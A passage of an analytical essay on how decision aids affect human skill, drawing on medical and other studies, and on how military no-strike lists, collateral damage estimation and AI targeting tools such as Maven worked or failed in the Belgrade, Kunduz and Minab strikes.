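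| Effect | Study that can detect it |
|---|---|
| Loss of a skill once held | Test people unaided before they use the aid and again after its removal, alongside similar people who never had it |
| Failure to acquire a skill | Randomly assign learners to practise with or without the aid, then test everyone unaided |
| Lower effort while the aid is present | Compare how people search and check when they expect help and when they don't |

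*AI as Teammate* (2026) points out that assessments show when someone has lost a skill, because earlier assessments recorded that the person was competent. A trainee who never acquired the skill has no earlier record of competence to compare against.

### Colonoscopy in Poland

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system to mark suspicious areas on the video as the doctor worked. A mark could appear before the doctor had noticed anything, so the system was not a critic.

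The centres were in a trial that switched the system on or off by date, so doctors had it only on some days. Budzyń and colleagues compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system arrived. The 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and in 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made almost no difference.

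This was an observational study with no comparison centres, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that tiredness or lack of time could explain the fall. The researchers could not check this because they had no record of how long doctors spent looking. They also did not know why more than a third of patients were examined, which limits how well the results can be adjusted for changes in the mix of patients.

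*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) adds that two other measures did not fall significantly, and argues that this is hard to reconcile with real skill loss. Only one of them supports this objection. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, did not change. But the average number of adenomas per examination fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure, though chance could more easily explain this fall (p = 0.071).

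Doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of the examinations *with* AI, which is below the rate before the system arrived. If the marks helped, something else was probably lowering detection on days with and without AI, perhaps workload or a different mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that the doctors' unaided work had got worse, and that randomised trials of these systems may show good results partly because their control groups have declined in the same way.

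Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Osmani doubted that someone with decades of experience could lose it in three months, and thought the doctors might have changed their habits instead. In a letter to the journal, Levartovsky and Kopylov suggested that doctors were waiting for the AI to mark polyps instead of searching for them. They cited an eye-tracking study in which doctors' eyes travelled less over the bowel wall when AI was on. Doctors who get used to waiting for the AI might continue to search less when it is off.

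In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) called the change "skill reallocation", meaning that when a tool reliably does part of a job, people practise that part less and attend to other parts. Van de Sande and colleagues considered this unsafe only if nobody preserves the abilities needed when the tool fails. Budzyń and two colleagues replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and called for trials to test whether the effect was real.

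### What happened when doctors stopped using the aid

A Norwegian trial came closer to measuring lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without a marking aid, then with one, then without it again. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

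| Doctors | Before the aid | With the aid | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's polyp detection rate differed significantly between the first and last phases. After the aid was removed, the experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original odds (95 per cent confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish study's odds ratio was about 0.7, which is below this interval, so a lasting loss of that size is unlikely here, although the two studies counted different kinds of growth. The experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the aid than without it, so they may have relied on it too little to lose much skill.

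The two results are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any decline may disappear once doctors stop using the aid. That would fit a change of habit better than a loss of skill. A Japanese study does conflict with the Polish one. Its doctors also alternated between aided and unaided examinations, but *Reply to Henry and East*, by the study's researchers, reports that unaided detection held up. The study ran for three years, though, and the doctors may have improved for other reasons in that time.

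In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) graded the Polish finding as a "signal", his label for evidence from a single study or a design open to confounding. The Norwegian trial makes a lasting loss look less likely, but it also had no comparison group and included only 13 doctors.

### Learning with an aid

For trainees, the concern is whether they learn to find polyps at all. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five randomised trials with 3,158 patients. Trainees and less experienced doctors found more adenomas while the marking aids were switched on, but the review names later unaided performance as the priority for future research. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did slightly better after the aid than before it. By then, they had been in the study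 for about two years on average, and they might have improved more without the aid.

Small studies of medical training with computer aids are encouraging. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with a marking aid later performed better colonoscopies, but they studied only six doctors and used existing records. *Artificial intelligence in radiology education* describes a randomised study of 12 trainee radiologists learning to classify breast ultrasound images. Those who learned with computer-aided diagnosis scored 52, compared with 54 for those taught by an expert and 38 for those who studied alone.

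Experiments outside medicine are larger and mostly less encouraging. The AI company Anthropic randomly assigned 52 software engineers to do a basic coding task with or without an AI assistant. Lenharo (2026) reports in *Is AI ruining our skills?* that those who used the assistant averaged 50 per cent on a quiz about the task, compared with 67 per cent for the others. The assistant users did particularly badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill needed to check an assistant's work.

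Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, gave online volunteers fraction problems to solve. Some could use a chatbot that had each solution and supplied it on request, which made it a recommending aid. After 11 or 12 problems, the chatbot was removed without warning and everyone solved three more problems alone. In the first experiment, the chatbot group solved 57 per cent of these and the control group 74 per cent. However, that experiment excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, which removed weak participants from the control group but not those who had got their answers from the chatbot. The second experiment used a test beforehand to fix this. The chatbot group then solved 71 per cent and the control group 77 per cent, a smaller but still statistically significant difference.

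The second experiment also asked people how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| For answers | 189 | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 82 | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 37 | 89% | 7% |
| Control group | 277 | 77% | 7% |

People who ignored the chatbot did much better than the control group, although both had worked alone. The groups must therefore have differed in ways that the three easy problems in the first test did not reveal. Such differences may also explain some of the gap between people who took answers and people who took hints, so that gap does not show that hints are harmless and answers are harmful.

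The skipping also matters for interpreting the scores. People don't forget how to subtract fractions in 15 minutes, and participants' pay did not depend on correct answers. Some of the lower scores probably came from people giving up sooner, so the experiment measured a mixture of missed practice and reduced effort.

Some evidence of long-term skill loss comes from accounting. Lenharo describes a 2018 study of accountants whose firm had used an automated system for more than a decade. When the system was removed, the accountants had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. The system was not AI, and it did the work itself rather than only recommending what to do.

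### Do critics preserve skill?

The case for critics is that a pilot who has to sketch a route before the computer comments on it practises route planning on every flight. If the computer finds a fault, he also gets feedback on his own mistake. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) gives a version of this argument, in which a genuine attempt counts as a check even if it reaches the wrong answer, but copying a correct answer does not.

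Feedback can teach. Silverman's participants solved most of his probability problems after three rounds of criticism, and clinicians in Kenya set off fewer red alerts as they got used to AI Consult. In both cases the critic was still available, so neither result shows what people could do without it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) recounts an experiment by Bastani and colleagues that did remove the help. High-school students who had practised mathematics with unrestricted AI did worse afterwards than students who had practised without AI. A tutor version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided this harm, but it did not make students better than those with no AI. Its hints also came before an answer, whereas a critique comes after one.

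*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to testing the two designs against each other. The study gave 628 people a task about recommending exercise. Some participants received the AI's choice with an ordinary explanation. Others received it with an explanation of why it was better than the choice a typical person would make. Another group made their own choice first, and the system then explained how the AI's choice differed from it, much as a differential critic would.

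People who saw the AI's choice compared with a typical person's learned significantly more than people who got ordinary explanations. People who had to choose first did not differ significantly in learning from those who saw this comparison, but choosing first left them feeling less competent and less in control. A recommending aid that addresses likely misunderstandings may teach as well as a critic does, at least over a single session.

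*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) surveyed experiments of this kind and found effects on unaided ability that ranged from clearly negative to clearly positive. The results tended to vary with whether the person or the machine did the thinking. The survey considers this a strong but unproven explanation, because none of the studies randomly assigned how people divided the work with the AI. A critiquing system settles part of that division by requiring the user to make an attempt, but it can't ensure a serious one.

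People may grow careless if they expect the critic to catch their errors. Someone with a spelling checker can type sloppily and fix whatever it underlines. Budzyń and colleagues cite a mammography experiment in which readers' ability to detect cancers fell significantly when they expected AI support. This is lower effort rather than lost skill, but if it continues for years, the practice meant to preserve the skill will be poor.

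The risk is probably greatest when the critic also suggests a fix. A busy pilot could draw a straight line through the storm, wait for the warning and accept the suggested route.

What people learn from a critic also depends on which problems it can detect. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* uses the term "mis-skilling" for picking up a distorted skill from faulty AI output. A pilot who flies between two storms every week without a warning may come to believe that such gaps are safe, when the program gave no warning only because it has no rule about them.

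Other measures may protect skill under either design. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that people regularly work or run simulations with the AI off, and that their performance with and without it be recorded separately. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), feedback on how people were using an AI assistant made them take fewer answers from it. When they later worked without it, they performed about as well as people who had never had it.

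### What this means for intelligence analysts

These studies tested doctors, engineers, accountants, students and online volunteers, so any conclusion about the analysts who propose military targets is an inference, though some inferences are reasonable. An analyst who scans aerial images with a program that marks possible vehicles searches visually, much as a doctor does during a colonoscopy, and could start waiting for the marks instead of looking. A new analyst who receives finished assessments will probably learn less about making them, as happened to engineers and schoolchildren.

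*Verification Learning Theory* describes a four-week study in which discussions with an AI improved people's judgements of factual claims at the time, but their unaided accuracy on new claims fell over the course of the study. Intelligence analysts also have to judge whether reports are true, so this task is closer to their work than fractions are. However, the study had no comparison group, so accuracy may have fallen because the later claims were harder.

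The size and speed of any effect on doctors' skill do not carry over to military analysts. Laboratories examine the polyps that doctors remove, so a hospital can calculate each doctor's detection rate every few months. An analyst may never find out whether a building was a command post. A military staff could therefore lose skill without noticing, unless it tested analysts without the program on old cases with known answers. Unlike doctors, analysts also face adversaries who disguise their activity, so they need to recognise things that neither they nor the program has seen before.

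If analysts seldom learn whether they were right, a critiquing system's comments could become their main source of correction. Good comments would then help analysts more than they help doctors, but analysts would also be less likely to discover when a comment was wrong.

### Why a critic depends more on skill

The formulas for comparing the two designs show how much each depends on its user. In the earlier example, people were right 80 per cent of the time alone and rejected half of the recommending aid's mistakes. Suppose their skill declines, so that they are right only 60 per cent of the time alone and decide correctly in 30 per cent of the cases where the aid is wrong. The other numbers stay the same, including the recommending aid's accuracy of 90 per cent.

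| Aid | Right decisions before the decline | Right decisions after it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 60% |
| Critic | 88% | 77% |
| Recommending aid | 92% | 90% |

With the critic, the drop in accuracy is obvious because every decision starts from the person's own answer. The true drop would probably be larger, since less skilled people would also be worse at correcting the faults the critic pointed out. With the recommending aid, accuracy hardly changes, even though people would now go wrong on 70 of the aid's 100 mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, instead of 50. An organisation that watched only its overall accuracy could easily miss this loss of skill until the aid broke down or met a situation it could not handle.

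By the same arithmetic, recommending becomes more attractive as users' skill declines. Before the decline, the recommending aid had to be right about 81 per cent of the time to match the critic, but afterwards only about 69 per cent. If recommendations caused the decline, an organisation could come to rely on them more because its staff could no longer do the work that a critic requires.

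## Collateral damage estimates and no-strike lists as critics

Armed forces already put proposed attacks through two checks that work much like a critic. One compares the target with a no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals. The other, collateral damage estimation, predicts how much a strike would harm nearby civilians and civilian property. Both test a person's proposal against fixed rules. If the proposal fails, the person revises it, drops it or sends it to someone more senior. Both checks are therefore analytical critics, although trained staff do much of the work that software does in the medical systems.

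The most recent full public account of the American procedure is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction that applies to all US commands. According to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, commands now use a classified successor, so some details have probably changed.

### Checking the target against a register

Each regional command keeps a no-strike list for its region. Diplomats, allies, aid organisations and intelligence agencies report protected places, and analysts enter each place in a military intelligence database with its location, outline and function code. Entries coded as hospitals, schools, places of worship, embassies, refugee camps and dams form the core of the list, and software can build a first version by retrieving them all.

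The check compares a target's identity and location with the no-strike list and returns a match or no match. Staff repeat it whenever the target list or the no-strike list changes, and check each target against the latest version before an attack. A match does not always rule out a strike, because a school or hospital can lose its legal protection if the enemy uses it for military purposes. But normally only the regional commander, or someone they designate, can take a place off the list, and the command has to record why. Exceptions apply when troops are under fire from a protected place, or when a strike is urgent and intelligence confirms that the place is being used for military purposes.

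Adding a place is much easier, because a command can list a site before anyone has verified it. If a school stands inside a military base, analysts must record it as a separate facility and assume it is a working school unless they can confirm otherwise. Under these rules, analysts raise some false alarms but miss fewer protected places, a sensible tradeoff when a miss could kill a classroom of children.

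### Estimating the harm around it

Collateral damage estimation starts with the target, the proposed weapon and a map of nearby civilian buildings. The analyst draws a hazard area around the target and looks for civilian objects inside it. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise it is "high" and the analyst moves to the next of five levels, which uses more detailed information and usually puts more restrictions on the weapon.

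| Level | What the analyst considers |
|---|---|
| 1 | The target and its surroundings, with the most cautious assumptions |
| 2 | Guided weapons in general |
| 3 | A particular weapon and how it is set to explode |
| 4 | Further restrictions, such as exploding only inside the target building |
| 5 | How many civilians the strike would probably kill or injure |

There can still be danger when the estimate is low. At the first three levels, the edge of the hazard area is where a person standing in the open would have just under a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. At the fourth, the limit is 1 per cent damage to nearby buildings from the blast.

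At the fifth level, the analyst compares the expected casualties with a cutoff set for the operation. If the estimate exceeds the cutoff, the target counts as "sensitive" and the strike goes up for review, in some cases to the defence secretary or the president. The cutoff therefore determines who may approve a strike but does not by itself forbid it. Defense Daily reports that US doctrine dropped this cutoff in 2018, though sending riskier strikes to more senior people does not require a single cutoff.

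The instruction also lists ways to reduce the harm, such as moving the aim point or changing the direction of attack. The procedure therefore helps shape the proposal as well as test it, like a critic that suggests remedies.

### A fictional strike

Suppose an analyst proposes to attack a warehouse where the enemy stores rockets. The warehouse is not on the no-strike list, but a clinic 90 metres away is. All the distances here are invented.

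| Check | Hazard distance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | – | No match for the warehouse |
| Level 1 | 300 m | High, because the clinic is inside |
| Level 2 | 200 m | High |
| Level 3 | 120 m | High |
| Level 4 | 50 m | Low, because the clinic is outside |

The commander can now consider the strike, but only with the weapon and settings that produced the low estimate. If the planners change the weapon, they have to estimate again.

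If the clinic were only 30 metres away, it would still be inside the hazard area at level 4, and the analyst would have to estimate casualties. Suppose the estimate is eight by day, when the clinic is open, and one at night, and the cutoff is five. The critique works whether the planners revise the plan to strike at night or refer the daytime strike to someone more senior.

Suppose the enemy moved its rockets out of the warehouse a year ago and a school moved in, but nobody updated the warehouse's record. The warehouse is still not on the no-strike list, and the estimate at level 4 is still low because it measures the danger to the clinic. Every result in the table stays the same, even though the strike would kill the pupils.

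### What a low estimate leaves open

Damage estimation misses the fictional school because it assumes that someone else has identified the target correctly. Analysts start from five basic questions, including whether the target has been positively identified. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff reworded that question in 2015 to reflect that identification is not primarily the estimator's responsibility. Vetting and validation, the earlier steps in target development, are supposed to establish the identification.

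An estimate can also miss civilians near a correctly identified target. It does not account for people walking or driving past unless someone can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. It assumes that the weapon will work as designed and ignores secondary explosions, which would matter if the target were a warehouse full of rockets. Commands should use images no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver, but even a recent image can be out of date because a family can take shelter in an empty house overnight.

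A low estimate also does not settle whether a strike is lawful. The law of armed conflict forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. Suppose two strikes are each expected to kill three civilians, but one would destroy a launcher about to fire on a town and the other an old truck. The second strike is much harder to justify, even though the estimates are the same. The estimate covers only the expected harm, so the commander still has to judge the military advantage and weigh the two.

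The instruction acknowledges these limits, warning analysts and commanders not to treat the figures as an exact science. It also says that the procedure should not be the sole reason to delay or prevent an attack on a lawful target. A commander may therefore proceed despite an unfavorable estimate if the rules of engagement allow it and the strike is lawful. This override often requires a more senior person's agreement, whereas a doctor can usually dismiss a drug warning on their own.

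### Belgrade: the data were wrong

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese journalists. The intended target was the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement agency about 300 metres away. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, explained the mistake to a congressional committee that July. An officer had tried to work out the headquarters' position from its street address and the numbering on nearby streets, a method unsuited to aiming a bomb, and had identified the wrong building.

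The no-strike check should have prevented the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, since embassies were on the list. But the embassy had moved in 1996, and none of the databases used to validate targets contained its new location. Reviewers checked the proposed coordinates against these databases and found no conflict. Some American officials had visited the new embassy, but nobody consulted them about the target.

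The database check failed, but one intelligence officer doubted that the building was the procurement agency and raised the question with colleagues. No one stopped the strike. The Chinese government rejected the American explanation. If Tenet's account is right, running the same check again would not have helped, because the database lacked the necessary information.

### Kunduz: nobody made the comparison in time

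The Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, was on the no-strike list with its correct location. On 3 October 2015 an American AC-130 gunship fired on it for about half an hour and killed 42 people. The crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized.

The US military's inquiry, which Central Command published in April 2016, reported that the crew had taken off early in response to an emergency, without a normal briefing or the no-strike list. Equipment faults then kept them from receiving the list in flight. After the aircraft moved away to avoid a possible missile threat, the coordinates of the intended target led its sensors to an open field. The crew searched nearby for a building that matched the description from the ground and chose the hospital. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its targeting system pointed to the correct building,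 but the crew stayed with the one they had chosen.

About a minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters. Staff there had the no-strike list but did not realise that the coordinates matched an entry on it. Twelve minutes into the attack, the charity's staff telephoned to say they were under fire, but nobody at the headquarters recognised the mistake until the shooting had stopped.

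A better list would not have prevented this. The same headquarters had both the proposed target and the no-strike list that would have ruled it out, but the comparison between them failed. Damage estimation did not provide a second check either. The instruction published two months later did not require an estimate for guns of the type the AC-130 carries, because their main danger comes from where the shells land, not from the size of each explosion.

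### Minab: warnings that commanders bypassed

The latest case is the American strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Airwars (2026), an organisation that records civilian casualties, counted at least 157 dead, the vast majority of them children. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that a preliminary military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have caused the mistake.

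The full findings were still secret in October. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the Pentagon would not release them before 3 November. The public account therefore depends largely on anonymous officials and is less certain than the accounts of Belgrade and Kunduz.

American records listed the school building as part of an Iranian naval base. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a digital tool that had no link to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years but did not update the database. In a July letter to the defence secretary, Senator Kaine (2026) asked why the building had remained on the target list when publicly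 available data clearly showed it was a school.

So far this resembles Belgrade, but there were also warnings. Cohen reported for CNN, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, that senior commanders bypassed database warnings that the intelligence on potential targets was severely out of date. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets at the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that the alerts were built into the software used to develop targets and called for staff to verify the intelligence again.

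The analyst's note was specific but never reached the people who needed it, while the alerts reached senior commanders but concerned only the age of the information. If 1,000 targets carried such an alert and three of the sites had become civilian, a commander who ignored every alert would be right 997 times. Doctors learn to dismiss drug warnings in the same way. But a low share of correct alerts does not excuse ignoring them when each mistake could kill more than a hundred people. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the laws of war require.

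A damage estimate would have been little help, even with a perfect map of the surroundings. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* concludes from the initial investigations that the school was the direct target of a precision strike, not collateral damage from an attack on the base. The estimator would therefore have treated the school as the target rather than as a nearby civilian building. The rule about recent images would not necessarily have exposed this, because it covers images used for the estimate and sets no deadline for updating the database record.

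The case is also weak evidence about AI that nominates targets. The Decoder reports that an AI system suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day of the campaign. But Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* found that the compound had probably been on a list that American staff compiled over decades. If so, people proposed the target and checked it repeatedly without correcting the error.

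### What the failures have in common

Each cause needs its own remedy. Missing data require new information, a skipped check requires a procedure that runs it every time, and an ignored warning requires better warnings or stricter rules about who may dismiss them. For example, a law requiring senior approval for every no-strike match would have made no difference in Belgrade, because there was no match.

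These cases can't show how often the checks fail, because disasters lead to inquiries, while a proposal that someone drops after finding a hospital on the no-strike list usually leaves no public trace. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield* makes this point in defence of the American record, arguing that attention to operations that went wrong distorts the sense of scale. The point is fair about the failure rate, but the cases are still good evidence of how the checks fail.

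Belgrade and Minab also show why a critic should not depend on the same information as the proposal. In the American system, analysts look up a target's function in the intelligence database, and the no-strike list comes from function codes in the same database. A school coded as a naval base is therefore both a plausible target and absent from the core of the no-strike list.

Suppose that *s* is the share of wrong targets whose error is also in the critic's data, and that the critic catches a share *d* of the others. It then catches only *d*(1 − *s*) of all wrong targets. The table starts with 20 wrong targets among 1,000 proposals and assumes that each check catches 90 per cent of the errors it can detect.

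| Checks | Wrong targets left if no errors are shared | Wrong targets left if half are shared |
|---|---|---|
| One check | 2 | 11 |
| Two checks using the same records | 0.2 | 10.1 |
| One check, then another using a separate source | 0.2 | 1.1 |

The numbers are invented, and they overstate how well the checks work because they rest on the assumption that two checks never miss the same error for any other reason. But they illustrate why repeated validation can be reassuring and nearly useless. At Minab, each review that relied on the old record would have added another approval without adding any evidence. Checking a recent public map once might have been more useful than all of those reviews.

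The military also learns less if it does not study its mistakes. Cohen reported that the third stage of the usual damage review, a thorough study of all the relevant intelligence, had not begun by early July. A US official replied that a separate investigation was meant to replace it. Sources also said that Central Command had restricted access to interviews that could have helped commanders who were still launching strikes. Without the interviews, those commanders could have kept trusting other records with the same fault.

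### Automating the checks

Software can already generate the no-strike list, display it over a map of planned attacks and draw hazard areas. The case for having it do more is strongest where people fail to make a simple comparison. At Kunduz, a program that checked every set of transmitted coordinates against the list could have raised an alarm in the minute before firing.

Automation helps less with missing data, and it can make bad data look precise. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that coordinates from some types of imagery are too inaccurate for automated estimation tools, even though a program would still draw a precise-looking circle around them. The Decoder describes delays to the system meant to replace the old target database and automate more of its upkeep.

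Automated casualty estimates raise a harder problem, because the number of people in a building changes from hour to hour. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine, from interviews with Israeli intelligence officers, that the Israeli army had used a program to estimate how many civilians were in homes in Gaza. The program reduced each home's usual number of occupants by the share of residents who had left the neighbourhood. If half had left, a house that normally held ten people counted as holding five. The officers said staff did not check how many people were actually in each house. The army replied that its procedures required an individual assessment of every target.

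This kind of average can be accurate for a neighbourhood but badly wrong for a single house. Suppose ten houses normally hold ten people each, and half of the residents leave. The program assigns five people to each house. But if the remaining residents have gathered in the strongest building, it may hold 32 people while the other nine houses hold two each. The average is still five. With a cutoff of ten, every house would pass, including the one with 32 people.

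### Whether the number replaces the judgement

Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, argues that AI tools may reduce proportionality to arithmetic. The law requires a commander to weigh civilian lives against military advantage, which have no common unit. A casualty cutoff replaces part of that judgement with a fixed number, and a program that quickly estimates casualties lets staff apply the cutoff to far more strikes. Dorsey sees AI as the next step in a longer trend towards quantifying warfare, and warns that commanders could make decisions that seem justified by the algorithm but break the law.

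Defenders of collateral damage estimates reply that the numbers are meant to inform the commander's judgement. French joint doctrine, published by the armed forces' doctrine centre (CICDE, 2014), describes damage estimation as a decision-support tool and not a restrictive framework. The American instruction calls it one input among many. But these official descriptions don't determine how people use the estimates. People who are tired and working at night may read more into a low estimate than it means, as clinicians could with AI Consult's green tick.

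In an interview with Defense Daily, Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended casualty cutoffs, arguing that they force commanders to discuss what harm is acceptable before an operation begins, which might not happen otherwise. A commander without a cutoff still makes a judgement, but outsiders have less to question afterwards.

The objection and the reply are each right about part of the procedure. An estimate above the cutoff brings in a more senior person and prompts more thought. Dorsey's worry is most convincing when the estimate falls below the cutoff, because it can then end the discussion. A commander could reduce this risk by stating the expected military advantage of a strike before seeing the casualty estimate, and by giving reasons even when the estimate is low.

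People can also test a numerical estimate by comparing it with what investigators later find on the ground, and they can correct the method if it is consistently too high or too low. Defense Daily quotes an argument for correcting errors in both directions, since overestimates rule out strikes needlessly and underestimates lead to strikes that kill people nobody expected to harm. The Pentagon says it already updates the method with data from weapons and strikes. But these updates can correct the estimates only if investigators count the civilian dead accurately, including those in buildings recorded as military.

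## What critiquing costs in time

Before the Minab strike, commanders rushing to supply targets reportedly bypassed warnings about old intelligence. Critiquing takes longer mainly because the person has to work out a proposal first. An experiment on missile control tested whether starting from a recommendation makes decisions faster and how it affects accuracy.

### Redirecting a missile in flight

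In the early 2000s the US Navy was developing a version of its Tomahawk cruise missile that controllers could redirect in flight. A new target might be an anti-aircraft launcher whose position was unknown until it began transmitting. The Navy expected to launch up to 128 missiles in one strike, so a controller would need to choose quickly which one to divert. Cummings and Guerlain, in *The Decision Ladder as an Automation Planning Tool*, tested whether having a computer rank the missiles would help. Guerlain had previously worked on AIDA, the blood-bank critic.

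The participants were 64 University of Virginia students who trained for about an hour and a half and had to pass a quiz. Each made two decisions using a printed table that showed the time left to redirect each missile that could reach the new target. In one trial, the table also had a circle beside each of the three candidates, with darker circles for better matches. The rating depended on the time to impact, the priorities of the missile and the target, and how long the missile could keep circling. For half of the students, the computer's top choice was wrong because of a piece of intelligence it could not take into account.

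Students decided significantly faster with the ranking (p < 0.001), but Cummings and Guerlain don't report how much faster. The students' accuracy did not differ significantly with and without the ranking (p = 0.222), but they made more mistakes when it was wrong than when it was right (p = 0.024). They took no longer to decide when it was wrong, so the conflicting intelligence does not seem to have made them stop and think.

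The evidence about errors is fairly weak. Students with a wrong ranking also had an extra piece of information to weigh, which may itself have made their task harder. The significance test was designed for pairs of answers from the same person, but each student apparently saw only one kind of ranking. The participants were also students making two decisions on paper rather than experienced controllers.

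Out of caution, Cummings and Guerlain left the ranking out of the next prototype. The computer would still filter out missiles that couldn't reach the target, a slow search with a definite answer, but the controller would choose among the rest without advice or critique. Nobody tested a version in which the student chose a missile and the computer then pointed out a problem, so the experiment can't show how long critiquing would have taken.

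### What Maven's speed figures measure

The Maven Smart System, the main American targeting software, includes a ranking much like the one that Cummings and Guerlain dropped. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an overview from the Washington think tank CSIS, AI models find possible targets in satellite or drone video, and the software draws a yellow box around each one. When a user selects a target, the software can propose and rank the aircraft or other weapons available to strike it. Maven is therefore a recommending aid at both steps, although people order the strikes and are supposed to validate the targets. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official quoted in Harper (2026), *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

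The best-known claim about Maven's speed appears in *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), which reported that about 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. Probasco's team interviewed people who had worked on the system and watched one exercise. But the claim compares exercises with a real war and includes no error rates for either cell. In 2025 the head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran part of the Maven programme, said the smaller team had matched and even exceeded the older one's performance (Breaking Defense, 2025). He had better access than Probasco, but he was promoting his own agency's work.

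Probasco also described Army leaders' goal of 1,000 good decisions an hour, counting decisions to reject a target as well as to choose one. No one had measured such a rate. If 20 people divided the work equally and each decision needed only one of them, each person would have 72 seconds per decision.

More recent figures from the Iran war are for strikes rather than reviews. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* quotes a sworn declaration in which Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said the military used AI to fire over 2,000 munitions at 2,000 targets within 96 hours. Stanley was in a position to know the totals, but his declaration doesn't show how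 much of the speed came from AI.

Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Maven, made a similar point in an interview, *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026). She said the first day's total was not necessarily due to AI, though US Central Command had told her that AI was speeding up its work. Staff may also have chosen many of the targets long before the war, as they probably did with the Minab compound.

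GZERO Media (2026), drawing on Manson's reporting, gives a figure closer to a review rate. Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included language models, and 5,000 afterwards. CSIS cites an anonymous official in Manson's book for a fivefold increase in speed, so both sources may be repeating the same claim. It is unclear what "process" covers. Manson described one Army targeter who was sceptical of the system at first but ended up clicking "accept, accept, accept", with little idea why the machine had picked each target.

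Much of the time Maven saves may not come from recommendations. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said analysts used to spend 97 per cent of their time collecting data and 3 per cent analysing it. Stanley said the work had involved eight or nine separate systems, which Maven replaced with one.

Suppose a 100-minute task was divided as Cukor described, with 97 minutes of data collection and 3 of analysis, and better software cut the data collection to 7 minutes. An analyst could then spend 30 minutes on analysis, ten times as long as before, and still finish in 37 minutes. Someone who worked out a proposal alone and then used a critic could also benefit from the faster data collection. An army that switched from recommending to critiquing would therefore lose only part of the speed that people attribute to Maven.

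### Gospel, Lavender and the 20-second review

The Israeli army has used two systems to propose targets in Gaza, the Gospel for buildings and other structures and Lavender for people. Vision of Humanity's *How AI Is Rewriting the Rules of Modern Warfare* reports that Lavender's database at one point identified 37,000 potential targets. Analysts checked the systems' output and passed the targets they accepted to a more senior intelligence officer, who could confirm the strike.

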